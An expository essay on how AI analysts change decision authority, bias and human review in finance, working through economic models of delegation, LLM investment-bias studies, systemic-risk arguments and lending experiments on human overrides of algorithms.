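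The usual reply is that analysts can become good investors without fixing spreadsheets late at night, and that AI leaves them more time for difficult questions. Solomon accepts much of this and suggests using AI to build the strongest case against an analyst's view. Beginners may also learn faster if they can ask for explanations and examples at any time. Sisodia cites a study of customer support in which an AI assistant raised novices' productivity much more than that of experienced workers. He calls this the "AI apprenticeship paradox", because the people AI helps most are often those who would have learned from doing the work themselves.

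A tool can make people more productive without making them more skilled. In the most relevant experiment Sisodia cites, high-school mathematics students with unrestricted access to GPT did better in practice but could do worse afterwards when they worked alone. A version designed as a tutor, with safeguards for learning, avoided much of the harm. The experiment supports both sides of the argument, since the effect depended on how the students used the tool. Adults who are paid to analyse companies may respond differently.

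Claims about finance often go further than this. CFA Institute's *The Perils of Declining Judgment in the Age of AI* (2026), an opinion essay, describes a decline in critical thinking and decision-making as already evident. It relies largely on research from outside finance, including Shaw and Nave's. Their experiments compared answers given with and without AI, so they are evidence that people defer to AI, not that their skills fade over time.

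The studies of analysts address the question only indirectly. In the FactSet study, the forecasts of lightly loaded analysts did not measurably improve, although these analysts should have been the first to benefit if AI frees time for judgement. They may have spent the time saved on their reports instead. The Italian ban is closer to a test of unaided skill, since it took ChatGPT away and the likely heavy users suffered most. But ChatGPT had been public for only four months, which is hardly long enough for experienced analysts to lose their skills, so the ban more probably just slowed them down.

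Evidence on junior jobs is also general. Sisodia cites Stanford research in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. The figure covers many occupations, and Sisodia warns against applying it to investment banking or accounting. He leaves open whether financial firms will hire fewer juniors or give them harder work, and whether AI speeds or slows the development of independent judgement.

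A firm could begin to answer the second question with its own staff. Sisodia proposes a training sequence in which juniors first do a task unaided, then do it with AI, look for errors planted in an AI-written document, defend their reasoning aloud and later apply it to a new company. He doesn't claim that the sequence has proved better than ordinary training, but it would at least produce measurements. For example, the fund that owns Norfield could change the debt cap in a memo from 3.5 to 5.3 and count how many reviewers open the loan agreement. To find out whether AI was responsible for a poor result, the fund would also need to test analysts who had learned to do the work without AI.

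## Formal authority and real authority when a machine advises

A manager who reviews an AI analyst's work can reject it, but that right is of little use without grounds for doing so. Aghion and Tirole based their theory of formal and real authority on this gap between the right to decide and actual control over decisions. Their model had human subordinates, but economists have since added an AI system to it. The result explains how a person can lose control of decisions without any change in the firm's rules.

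### Why a superior approves what she cannot judge

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate choose one project from several that look alike until somebody investigates. At least one of the projects would do serious harm. Either person can investigate, and more effort makes them more likely to learn what every project would yield. If the superior learns this, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate proposes. If she learns nothing, choosing for herself is too risky, so she approves his proposal, which Aghion and Tirole call rubber-stamping.

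If some of his possible proposals would harm her, her one defence is to withhold approval until he produces evidence that the one he is making is not among them. This works only if she can check the evidence. An investment committee can ask to see the covenant in Norfield's loan agreement, but nobody can show it that next year's earnings forecast is right.

Real authority also moves to subordinates when the superior is overloaded, when a decision is urgent or when several superiors share control. A manager with sixty holdings and a few hours before the market opens is overloaded and faces urgent decisions.

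The superior's loss of control has a benefit, because a subordinate who expects to get his way works harder to find good projects. A firm may therefore sensibly hand over formal authority too, especially where the decision matters little to the superior or she trusts the subordinate's aims. Overruling an AI analyst does not reduce its effort, so giving it the final say does not increase that effort, but it can change how hard the person working beside it tries.

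### A committee, a manager and an AI analyst

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapted the model to study this effort. They asked when an organisation should give the final say to a person and when to an AI. At the pension fund that owns Norfield, the committee would choose between the portfolio manager and the AI analyst.

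| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E | The AI's capability: the probability that it learns what every option would yield |
| e | The manager's effort, which equals the probability that the manager learns the same |
| g(e) | The cost of that effort to the manager, which rises faster and faster |
| B, b | What the committee and the manager each gain from their own favourite option |
| α | The share of B that the committee gets from the manager's favourite |
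| β | The share of b that the manager gets from the committee's favourite |

The two congruence parameters, α and β, measure how well the parties' interests match, with 1 meaning full agreement, and they can differ. For example, a manager may like well-known shares because they are easy to defend to clients, and the committee loses little by holding them. But the committee's favourite may be an obscure share that would give the manager many awkward meetings. If the AI has learned the payoffs, it always reports the committee's favourite. If neither the AI nor the manager learns anything, the fund does nothing and both sides get zero.

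When the manager has the final say, an informed manager picks their own favourite, and an uninformed one accepts whatever the AI has found. When the AI has the final say, the fund uses the manager's research only if the AI has found nothing. The committee's expected payoffs are therefore

*manager decides: eαB + (1 − e)EB*

*AI decides: EB + (1 − E)eαB*

The manager works until a little more effort would cost as much as it brings in. Writing g′(e) for the cost of that extra effort, the conditions are

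*manager decides: (1 − βE)b = g′(e)*

*AI decides: (1 − E)b = g′(e)*

Because β is at most 1, a manager with the final say works at least as hard as one without it. With the final say, the manager gains from research even when the AI also has an answer, because the manager can then choose their own favourite over the committee's. If the AI has the final say, the manager gains from research only when the AI has no answer. In both cases, the manager works less as the AI improves.

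Suppose effort costs e²/2, so that g′(e) = e, and that b = 1, B = 100, α = 0.95 and β = 0.5. If the AI finds the answer 60% of the time, a manager in charge chooses an effort of 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The committee then expects 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 0.6 × 100 = 84.5. The other results are calculated in the same way.

| | E = 0.6, manager decides | E = 0.6, AI decides | E = 0.96, manager decides | E = 0.96, AI decides |
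|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's effort | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Cases settled by the manager's research | 70% | 16% | 52% | 0.2% |
| Cases settled by the AI's recommendation | 18% | 60% | 46% | 96% |
| Cases in which the fund does nothing | 12% | 24% | 2% | 4% |
| Committee's payoff | 84.5 | 75.2 | 95.5 | 96.2 |

At the lower capability the committee should leave the manager in charge, even though each of the AI's choices is worth 100 to the committee and each of the manager's is worth 95. Giving the AI the final say would reduce the manager's effort so much that in a quarter of cases neither would find anything. At the higher capability there is little left for the manager to find, and giving the AI authority is slightly better. With these numbers the two arrangements are equally good at a capability of about 0.944. The working paper also gives a simplified condition for this cost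 function that would make AI authority better at every capability, but that condition contradicts the paper's payoff equations.

The middle rows are the most relevant to real authority. If the fund upgrades its AI and leaves the manager in charge, the share of cases that the AI's recommendation settles, (1 − e)E, rises from 18% to about 46%. If the manager kept working as hard as before, it would rise only to about 29%, so most of the increase comes from the manager doing less research. The fund's rules, its organisation chart and the signature on the file would stay the same. The EU's highest court has looked beyond who signs. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, it treated a credit score as itself the decision where the lender draws strongly on it.

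In the example, this shift raises the committee's payoff by 11. The manager's reduced effort is a sensible response to a better adviser, unlike the careless acceptance that Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender. A firm whose staff approved more and more of an AI's recommendations could not tell from the approval rate alone whether they were responding sensibly or carelessly.

### Why a firm might prefer a weaker AI

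The 84.5 looks worse beside what the committee would get with no AI at all. A manager who had to rely entirely on their own research would choose an effort of 1, always find an answer and give the committee 95. Substituting the manager's effort into the payoff gives

*payoff when the manager decides = B × [α + βE(E − α)]*

The second term is negative until E reaches α. In this example, an AI that finds the answer less than 95% of the time does more harm by reducing the manager's effort than good by finding answers. The payoff falls to about 83.7 at a capability of 0.475, then recovers. If the best AI on the market were below 0.475, the fund would do better with a less capable one, and best with none.

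This result depends heavily on how easily the manager can find things out, and no real manager is certain to learn everything. If research cost twice as much, a manager working alone would find the answer only half the time and the committee would expect 47.5. An AI with a capability of 0.6 would raise that to about 72, and every further improvement would help. A manager with sixty holdings is probably closer to this case. The weaker-AI result seems more relevant to a specialist who covers a few companies thoroughly and would stop doing so if a tool were usually right.

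Miller (2020), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports Athey's summary: a firm might leave people in charge even when the AI could decide better, because being in charge makes them pay attention. Among the four cases that Athey and colleagues name, a "replacement" AI has the final say and an "augmentation" AI advises a person who stays in charge, and both should be as good as possible. An "unreliable" AI also has the final say, but the firm keeps it below its technical best so that people keep looking for what it misses.

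The fourth, the "antagonistic" AI, sometimes recommends things that the person in charge dislikes. If half of the AI's answers at a capability of 0.6 are options worth 90 to the committee and only 0.1 to the manager, the manager's effort rises from 0.70 to 0.82, because leaving matters to the AI has become less pleasant. The committee's payoff rises from 84.5 to about 88.2, although the AI's advice has got worse. In Miller's hiring example, an unbiased AI might provoke a biased hiring manager into reading every application to argue for a favourite, which increases effort but also preserves the bias.

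A fund seems unlikely to buy an irritating AI on purpose, and a manager who disliked its advice could stop using it. The more practical lesson is that a firm cannot judge an AI analyst by testing it on its own. The firm has to measure how well the manager and the AI perform together, and how much research the manager still does a few months after the system arrives.

### What the model leaves out

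In Athey and colleagues' basic model, the AI either finds the right answer or gives none, and the manager can verify any answer it gives. A language model asked about Norfield will normally return a recommendation whether or not it has found the covenant, and nobody can verify its forecast in advance. The basic model leaves out confident wrong answers, the errors that human reviewers are most often there to catch. The extension with disliked recommendations comes closer, but even there the AI's worse options benefit the firm.

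The results also depend a good deal on the order of events. In the model, the manager decides how hard to work before hearing from the AI, but at many firms the AI's report comes first. Suppose the manager could see whether the AI had found an answer before choosing how much research to do. At a capability of 0.6, the committee would then expect 96.5 with the manager in charge and 98 with the AI in charge, both better than having no AI. The manager would work hard exactly when the AI had failed. This requires an AI that reports when it has found nothing. If every report looks equally finished, the manager cannot tell which ones need work, and the original timing is more realistic.

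Athey and colleagues also leave out pay, job design and changes over time. A bonus for good results, or the fear of explaining a loss to a client, could keep a manager working under either arrangement. But a manager who researches less this year may be worse at it next year. The model also assumes that an informed manager is worth listening to, which can be settled only by measuring how overrides turn out.

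Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, separate prediction, which machines supply, from judgement, which means working out what the possible outcomes are worth when nobody can write this down for a machine. They also show that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would have made those decisions better. This can be reasonable for a busy manager. Spending an afternoon on Norfield's loan agreement might improve that decision, but the manager may have a better use for the time. So a manager who accepts a recommendation may still have had something to add.

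### Control through options and wording

Both models assume that the AI works for the firm. Athey and colleagues mention that it is hard to give an AI the right objective, but the AI in their model recommends the option the committee prefers unless somebody has biased it. A real AI analyst comes from a supplier that trained it for many customers, and nobody at the fund chose its leanings.

Such leanings can affect a decision even if the manager reads every word and decides freely. Suppose the AI analyst offers two options for Norfield, to sell half the shares now or to keep them all. The manager may weigh these carefully and never consider an option the analyst left out, such as asking Norfield's bank whether it would waive a breach. Wording can also affect the decision. "One chance in three of a breach" and "likely to meet its covenant" describe the same forecast but can lead to different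 decisions.

*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies this to AI bought from a supplier. Park works at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, but writes in a personal capacity. He describes "stacked delegation", in which a firm delegates judgement to an AI system whose limits the supplier has already set. The supplier trains the model towards values such as safety and honesty, the firm writes the instructions and the user asks the questions. The firm and the user can change the instructions and questions, but they cannot undo the training.

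Park tested how firmly that training holds. He wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with one option that matched the values suppliers train for and another that served a legitimate business aim. In one, tests at a food company show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor it or stop and find the source. Each model answered 50 times with neutral wording and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: duty to shareholders, a financial crisis and competition. Park counted a reversal when a model that had favoured the option matching the supplier's values under neutral wording chose the business option in most of its answers under pressure.

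| Model | Dilemmas in which it first favoured the supplier's kind of option | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before the supplier's final training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after that training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 |

The two versions of Llama share the same design, so the later training must account for the difference between them. But a firm has not necessarily lost something valuable, since many investors would be glad of an adviser that still chose to stop contaminated food in a crisis. The untrained version also started close to 50-50 even in the dilemmas counted here, choosing the supplier's kind of option 58% of the time on average, so a small push or chance could change its choice. These were also small models answering short, generic questions, and a long brief with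 real figures might change a stronger model's answers more easily.

The supplier's choice did make a difference. On dilemmas about the welfare of third parties, pressure reversed GPT-5 mini's recommendation in 78% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5's in 11%. Park also had both versions of Llama rank five groups with a claim on a company, in decisions such as setting a dividend. The model put shareholders first in 69% of its answers before the final training and in 28% afterwards, when it most often put customers first. A pension fund invests as a shareholder, so it would want to know about such a change before asking the model whether a dividend is too generous.

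### Leanings towards particular shares

*Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) found that seven leading language models of the time consistently favoured particular investments, such as Apple's shares. That could reflect a judgement that Apple was a good company to own, rather than a bias. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out this explanation in *Your AI, Not Your View* by balancing the evidence they gave the models.

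They took 427 companies that had been in the S&P 500 index of large US companies for five years. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented equal numbers of arguments for buying and selling each share, all predicting a move of 5%. Six models then chose "buy" or "sell" ten times per share, with the arguments in a different order each time. Since the arguments cancelled out, the researchers attributed any steady choice to what the model had absorbed in training. They measured it as

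*preference = |number of "buy" answers − number of "sell" answers| ÷ 10*

A model that gave the same answer nine times out of ten would score 0.8. Meta's Llama 4 Scout scored between 0.75 and 0.96 depending on the industry, and GPT-4.1 between 0.34 and 0.48. A model that tossed a coin every time would score about 0.25 on average, so GPT-4.1's leanings were weak. Llama 4 Scout's highest score was in energy, DeepSeek-V3's in technology and Qwen3-235B's in utilities.

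The paper's measure takes an absolute value, so ten "sell" answers score as high as ten "buy" answers. It therefore cannot show the preference for large companies that the paper describes. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.86 for the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 for the smallest, which means its answers were more one-sided for large companies, perhaps because its training data included more about them.

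To test for a preference in investment style, the researchers paired an argument that a recent price trend would continue with one that it would reverse, using each equally often as the case for buying and for selling. All six models favoured reversal more often, though for two of them the difference could be chance. If the fund's policy is to follow trends, a model with this preference would repeatedly give advice that conflicts with it.

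Evidence did not easily change these views. The models nearly always changed their first choice when given only arguments against it, but did so far less often when given a mixture with more arguments against than for. In the test on investment style, most models changed their choice less than 60% of the time, even when the opposing argument predicted a move of 15% and the supporting one 5%. The models with the strongest preferences generally changed their choices least often.

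The test uses invented arguments with a single number attached, which are very different from a real research file, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Lee and colleagues say that a model trained to reason step by step might simply compare the numbers, which would make the test useless for that model. A fund can still adapt the method with little effort. It can give its AI analyst balanced arguments about the shares it owns and score the direction of any bias as well as its size.

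### Opinions picked up from the documents

An AI analyst can also pick up a preference from what it reads. In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) collected 8,868 analyst reports, each with the analyst's rating (bullish, neutral or bearish) in its first sentence. Models read each report and gave their own rating. Hu and Zhao repeated this with the first sentence removed, and again with a false rating in its place. The rest of the report, about 4,000 tokens on average, stayed the same.

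| Model | Agreed with the analyst, rating removed | Agreed with the analyst, rating shown | Agreed with a false rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 87.4% | 94.6% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.5% | 95.9% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.5% | 90.6% | 35.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 96.4% | 60.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 87.6% | 97.6% | 11.5% |

High agreement without the rating is unsurprising, because the analyst's opinion runs through the whole text and 72% of the ratings were bullish. The results with false ratings are more informative. With no rating in view, GPT-5.1 disagreed with the real analyst in 12.6% of cases, so its own reading could have matched the false rating in at most 12.6%. When one sentence giving a false rating was included, it matched that rating in 33.5% of cases. Across all the models, the results Hu and Zhao print show a match with the false rating in about 38% of cases, though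 their text gives the average as about 30%. Larger models were not always more resistant, since GPT-4.1 followed the false rating far more often than the small Gemma 7B.

Only 26 of the 8,868 reports by brokers' analysts were bearish. If a fund feeds such reports to its AI analyst, the AI may therefore repeat the brokers' optimism. The manager would then have what looks like a second opinion but is partly a copy of the first.

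Hu and Zhao also removed every sentence with strongly opinionated words. This made the models more independent, and most became more accurate when judged against later share returns. GPT-4.1 reached 35.9% and the best model 37.7%, compared with 33.1% for the analysts themselves. These are all poor results, because 40% of the shares turned out neutral by the study's definition, so answering "neutral" every time would have been more accurate.

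### When many funds use the same models

One fund with a biased adviser has a problem of its own. If hundreds of funds use the same few models, their mistakes may coincide. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021, as *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) recounts, that a group can become worse off by adopting a common algorithm even if it beats every alternative that its members have. A standard formula shows how this can happen. If *n* funds make forecasts with a typical error of *s*, and *r* is the correlation between any two funds' errors, the typical error of their average forecast is

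*s × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ n)*

Suppose 25 funds forecast Norfield's earnings, each with a typical error of 10 million. If their errors are independent, the average forecast is typically off by only about 2 million. Then all 25 adopt an AI analyst that cuts each fund's typical error to 8 million but gives the errors a correlation of 0.9. Every fund has a better forecast, but the average is now typically off by 7.6 million. Share prices depend on something like the average, so Norfield's price would become less reliable.

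If the human analysts' errors already had a correlation of 0.5, their average forecast was out by 7.2 million before they used the common AI, and the AI makes little difference. Analysts read the same filings, talk to the same executives and, judging by Hu and Zhao's sample, nearly all avoid saying "sell". The case against shared models therefore depends on how much more alike their errors are than those of the people they replace, which the studies described here did not measure in real markets.

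*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) lists reports in which the Bank of England, the Financial Stability Board, the International Monetary Fund and the international body of securities regulators treat concentration and correlation in AI as possible threats to financial stability. Algorithms caused this kind of trouble before language models existed. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, trading programs with similar rules reacted to one another, and US shares briefly lost nearly $1 trillion in value.

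Using a different supplier may not help much. In the simulated markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two very capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak models from the same company. Each fund has good reason to pick the most capable model available, so funds could come to act alike without anyone intending it. Some agreement is harmless, since two accurate forecasters will agree whenever both are right. But models may also behave alike when they would do better to differ. In an experiment by Ballestero, Hosseini, Khanna and Shorrer, also recounted in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, language models kept making similar choices in games that rewarded players for differing, whereas people chose differently from one another.

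Other results point the other way. Three of the six models in *Your AI, Not Your View* were firmest about energy, but the other three each favoured a different industry. In the Alpha Arena contests, one model made nine times as many trades as another under identical instructions. The models' shared leaning towards reversals could even calm a market, because buying after a fall slows the fall. Price changes may also reduce agreement. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* simulated a freight market in which AI agents chose carriers. The agents agreed to an extreme degree at first, but whether this lasted depended on how the market was organised, since prices, capacity and ratings responded to what they did. Similarly, a share that every AI analyst recommends becomes expensive, which gives any analyst that considers the price a reason to stop recommending it.

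Selling is more dangerous if falling prices trigger more sales. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* modelled automated wealth managers and found that spreading clients among different AI providers did not reduce market-wide selling, but making the automation less synchronised did. For the owners of Norfield, whose model each fund uses would then matter less than whether every fund has set its agent to sell when the chance of a breach passes one in three. A committee can change such a threshold, or require a person to review large sales first, without changing the model.

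It may be harder to return to human analysts once a market depends on shared models. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) sets out a theory in which people's skills decline as they rely on AI. Because its own judgement has worsened, a fund would return to it only if the AI performed much worse than it did when the fund adopted it. The theory assumes this loss of skill, and the evidence for it among financial analysts is still thin. If the assumption holds, a fund that keeps some analysts working without AI also preserves its ability to return to human judgement.

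## Whether human overrides improve the decision

A reviewer who examines a recommendation closely and rejects it has real authority over the decision, but may still make it worse. An override, a human decision that departs from the machine's recommendation, can correct a mistake or create one. Whether overrides help overall depends on how often the machine is wrong and how skilled the reviewer is. Most of the good evidence comes from lending, where lenders make many decisions and soon see whether borrowers keep up with their payments.

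### The arithmetic of an override

For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan, let *e* be the share of the machine's verdicts that are wrong. The reviewer catches a share *c* of those errors and wrongly reverses a share *w* of the correct verdicts. Overriding reduces the number of errors only if

*e × c > (1 − e) × w*

The numbers in this table are illustrative and cover 200 decisions.

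| | Good reviewer | Weaker reviewer | Good reviewer, better machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's error rate | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Share of errors caught | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of correct verdicts wrongly reversed | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Errors before review | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Errors corrected | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Errors created | 9 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Errors after review | 17 | 21 | 13.5 |

On balance, the good reviewer removes three errors and the weaker one adds one. If the machine's error rate halves, even the good reviewer adds more errors than they remove, because there are fewer errors to find and more correct verdicts to overturn by mistake. The good reviewer helps only when the machine is wrong in more than 7.7% of cases. A firm that upgrades its AI analyst therefore cannot assume that its old review process still helps. The reviewer's skill may also change, since people in Athey and colleagues'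 model do less research as the AI improves.

If both kinds of mistake cost the same, overrides help when more than half of them are right. If the costs differ, the threshold changes. Suppose a bank loses eight times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one. Refusing a loan the machine approved then pays if the reviewer is right more than one time in nine, but approving a loan the machine refused pays only if the reviewer is right more than eight times in nine.

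Disagreeing with the machine is not enough reason to override it. Suppose the machine is right 90% of the time, the reviewer working alone is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 52 of 200 decisions, with the machine right in 36 of these and the reviewer right in 16. A reviewer who overrides the machine every time they disagree will make 40 errors, compared with the machine's 20. To do better than the machine, the reviewer has to override it selectively, correcting more errors than they introduce.

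### People and machines on the same car loans

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared human underwriters, who assess loan applications, with a fully automated system. Car loan applications were randomly assigned to one or the other, and the sample was 140,000 applications, according to their working paper. The automated system's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The default figure is relative, so if 100 in every 1,000 loans from human underwriters defaulted, about 93 in every 1,000 from the automated system would.

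People and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, people did much worse, while the machine's results stayed fairly stable. The gap was also wider at approval thresholds where underwriters' interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's. According to *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the underwriters had a reason to price loans too low, because a low price won the customer.

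This experiment compared human underwriting with full automation, so it did not test overrides. But it gives a reason to doubt the common rule of thumb that a firm should automate easy cases and send difficult ones to a person, because the human underwriters were weakest on the difficult loans. A firm that follows this rule needs some evidence that its reviewers have relevant knowledge about the difficult cases that the machine lacks.

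Not all lenders have concluded that they should automate. Khoei found that the use of automated underwriting for car loans varied widely, both between lenders and within them. To explain this variation, she studied how the systems performed when the COVID-19 pandemic made borrowers' data less certain. A lender could not tell from Jansen and colleagues' averages how its own system would perform in such a period.

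### A slider for changing the machine's figure

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) came closer to testing overrides. They worked with Credit2B, which scores business customers for suppliers who are in effect lenders, because they deliver goods and let the customer pay later. A neural network predicted whether each customer would pay on time, and Credit2B turned the prediction into a recommended credit limit. The average supplier had more than 7,000 customers, too many to study one by one.

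At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers got an on-screen slider, initially set at the recommended limit, which they could move up or down to reflect their expertise and private information. The other half saw no change but could still depart from the recommendation to some extent. Before the experiment, the average loan differed from the recommended limit by 62%. The experiment therefore compares more human discretion with less, rather than human decisions with a machine's.

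After the change, the suppliers with the slider departed from the recommendations by 18% more than the others. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and shifted credit towards customers with lower scores without lending more in total.

Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more among the suppliers with the slider. Their customers' credit scores from Experian, a separate rating company, improved by two to three points more on a 100-point scale. The improvement came from private companies with no social-media accounts. Extra discretion made no detectable difference for private companies that used social media or for listed companies. Costello and colleagues conclude that the machine could already use public information, including the informal kind, and that people helped where there was very little of it.

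Discretion led to worse payment records among customers that many suppliers competed to serve. But total orders grew by 68% more at the suppliers with the slider. These suppliers may have knowingly accepted late payers to win sales, which the machine was not instructed to consider. The order figures cover whole suppliers, so it is unclear whether the risky customers placed the extra orders. If they did, some overrides that look like errors when judged by credit score were sound business decisions.

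The test lasted only two months, and the researchers had not registered their customer groups in advance, which makes a chance finding in one group more likely. Costello also sits on Credit2B's advisory board. Still, random assignment makes the study the best evidence that letting people adjust a machine's figure can improve the result.

### A lender that brought its loan officers back

Chen and colleagues studied a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, that has tried three ways of making loan decisions. Loan officers made them from 2016 to 2020. An AI system then decided alone until mid-2023, when the company put officers back in charge with the AI as their adviser. Regulators had capped the company's interest rate at 24%, so the AI could no longer fully offset a high risk with a high rate. Competition was also pushing the company towards customers for whom soft information probably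 mattered more.

The AI now draws on more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then assigns the case at random to an officer, who reads the report, talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and decides. Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. They measured each officer's contribution as

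*contribution = 100 × (profit on the officer's terms − estimated profit on the AI's terms) ÷ amount lent*

The officers helped slightly, adding an average profit of 0.209% of the amount lent, but they reduced the profit in about 43% of loans. Their worst decisions lost more than their best ones gained, with contributions ranging from −23.59% to +11.40% after the most extreme values were capped.

Average profit per loan was 8.6% higher on the officers' terms than on the AI's (13,153 yuan against 12,109). But the officers also approved 27% more credit than the AI recommended, an average of 161,846 yuan, and charged lower interest over a longer period. Each yuan of credit therefore earned less than it would have on the AI's terms. Whether the officers showed better judgement depends on what else the company could have done with the extra money.

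The researchers did not observe how the loans would have turned out on the AI's terms, so they assumed that the same borrowers would have been just as likely to repay a different amount at a different rate. The AI had advised against about 60% of the loans, and for these the researchers assumed that the company would have lent the money to others at the previous month's average rate. Very few borrowers failed to repay what they had borrowed, partly because the company pursues debts hard, including through borrowers' relatives. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether officers can spot a borrower who will default.

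It is more informative about when officers do better or worse. The table converts the effects that Chen and colleagues report into percentage points of the amount lent.

| Circumstance | Examples | Change in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| The officer used soft information | Family support for the borrower, an explanation of a lawsuit, a referral by an existing client | +0.2 to +0.5 points |
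| The officer's interests conflicted with the company's | The same home town as the borrower, pressure to catch up with colleagues' approvals | −0.6 to −1.0 points |
| The officer distrusted the AI or was tired | Asking for data that the AI had already processed, deciding at peak hours | −0.2 to −1.5 points |

Any one of the harmful circumstances could cancel the average gain of about 0.2 points. The useful information was often simple. For example, one officer noted that a borrower with a pending lawsuit was the plaintiff, which makes the lawsuit much less worrying. The evidence on distrust is weaker, because one measure of distrust is whether the borrower also had loans elsewhere. Such a borrower is harder to assess, so an officer could get the case wrong without distrusting the AI.

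In July 2024 the company began to judge officers explicitly on the quality of their loans as well as the number. Soft information then added more to profit and conflicts of interest did less damage, but distrust and fatigue did more damage. The comparison covers two halves of one year, so something else may have changed. If the new policy was responsible, it made officers more careful without making them less tired, and may have encouraged them to second-guess the AI.

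### Fewer and better-chosen disagreements

The reviewer in the arithmetic example needed a way to tell good disagreements from bad ones. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment on this, which varied whether loan application evaluators could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation.

In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu said the algorithm was already very accurate, so following it was usually sensible. Evaluators and the algorithm together did better than either alone, but the gain came from a fairly small set of cases in which evaluators corrected the algorithm's mistakes. Frequent disagreement made decisions worse. The useful overrides came mostly when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict one another or did not fit the case. As a hypothetical example, an algorithm might reject an applicant but list a long record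 of punctual repayment among the main factors.

Showing evaluators the reasons made them better at choosing when to disagree with the algorithm, so *c* rose relative to *w*. They did not disagree much more often. They mainly corrected the algorithm by approving good applicants it would have refused, without a significant increase in bad loans.

In a related experiment at an Asian microloan company, reported in *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang found that evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. This suggests that explanations matter most when there is a lot to read. The result seems to conflict with the FactSet study, in which richer reports were associated with less accurate forecasts among busy analysts. One possible reason for the difference is that an explanation shows which facts counted, whereas a longer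 report leaves the analyst to work that out.

### What a banker's approval adds to the advice

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, studied advice that passed from a machine through a banker to a customer. They worked with a large German savings bank that was considering offering its customers investments in personal loans. They trained a neural network on about a million past loans to predict defaults, and it was right about 73% of the time on loans outside its training data.

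In September 2021, 27 bankers each assessed ten loans. They recorded their own risk rating and recommendation, then saw the AI's risk rating and gave a final answer. A correct recommendation could earn them ten euros. The bankers moved towards the AI's view but departed from its recommendation in 30% of cases. Their final advice was three percentage points less accurate than the AI's. Those two figures imply that about 45% of the overrides were right. With so few bankers, the true effect could plausibly lie between a loss of eight points and a gain of two, so the difference may be due to chance.

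The researchers then gave 130 customers €100 to invest in each of ten loans, with a chance of receiving the proceeds of one decision. Customers decided first alone and then again after receiving advice. One group learned that the advice came from an AI, and a second learned that it came from a banker working with an AI. A third group received the banker's AI-assisted advice but heard only about the banker. The AI's advice and the bankers' advice were each right for seven of the ten loans.

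Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice when a banker had worked on it with the AI than when it came from the AI alone. Where the two kinds of advice were identical, 79% of decisions matched the banker's, compared with 68% for the AI's. The effect was 21 points for risky loans and not clearly present for safer ones. Customers who heard only about the banker followed the advice about as often as those who also knew of the AI, so the effect probably didn't come from a belief that two advisers are better than one. A follow-up online experiment suggested that the cause was emotional trust in the adviser rather than a belief that the advice was more accurate.

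Following the advice more closely paid off, because it was right more often than not. Yang and colleagues estimate that final payoffs were 45% higher with the banker involved. They calculated this from logarithms, which give great weight to avoiding a near-total loss, so the average gain in euros may have been much smaller. They also warn that the banker's involvement could lose customers money if the AI were unreliable. The bankers made the advice more persuasive but not more accurate, whereas laws requiring human oversight rely on the person to catch mistakes.

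### Why the results differ

The studies differ most in what the person knew. Yang's bankers saw the same seven facts about each loan as the AI, so they could improve on it only by reading those facts better than a program trained on a million loans. Chen's officers met their borrowers, and Costello's suppliers had traded with theirs. People clearly improved a machine's credit assessment only in the experiments where they had private information or could see when the machine's reasoning did not fit the case. Similarly, in medicine, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that giving radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, while giving them contextual information about the patient did.

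Private information helps only if the person has a reason to use it well. An officer from the borrower's home town may know more about the borrower but may also be more inclined to do them a favour. The officers in Chen's study did worse in such cases, so favouritism seems to have outweighed any extra knowledge. The bankers in Germany had no such conflict because the researchers paid them for correct advice. This may be one reason their overrides did little harm.

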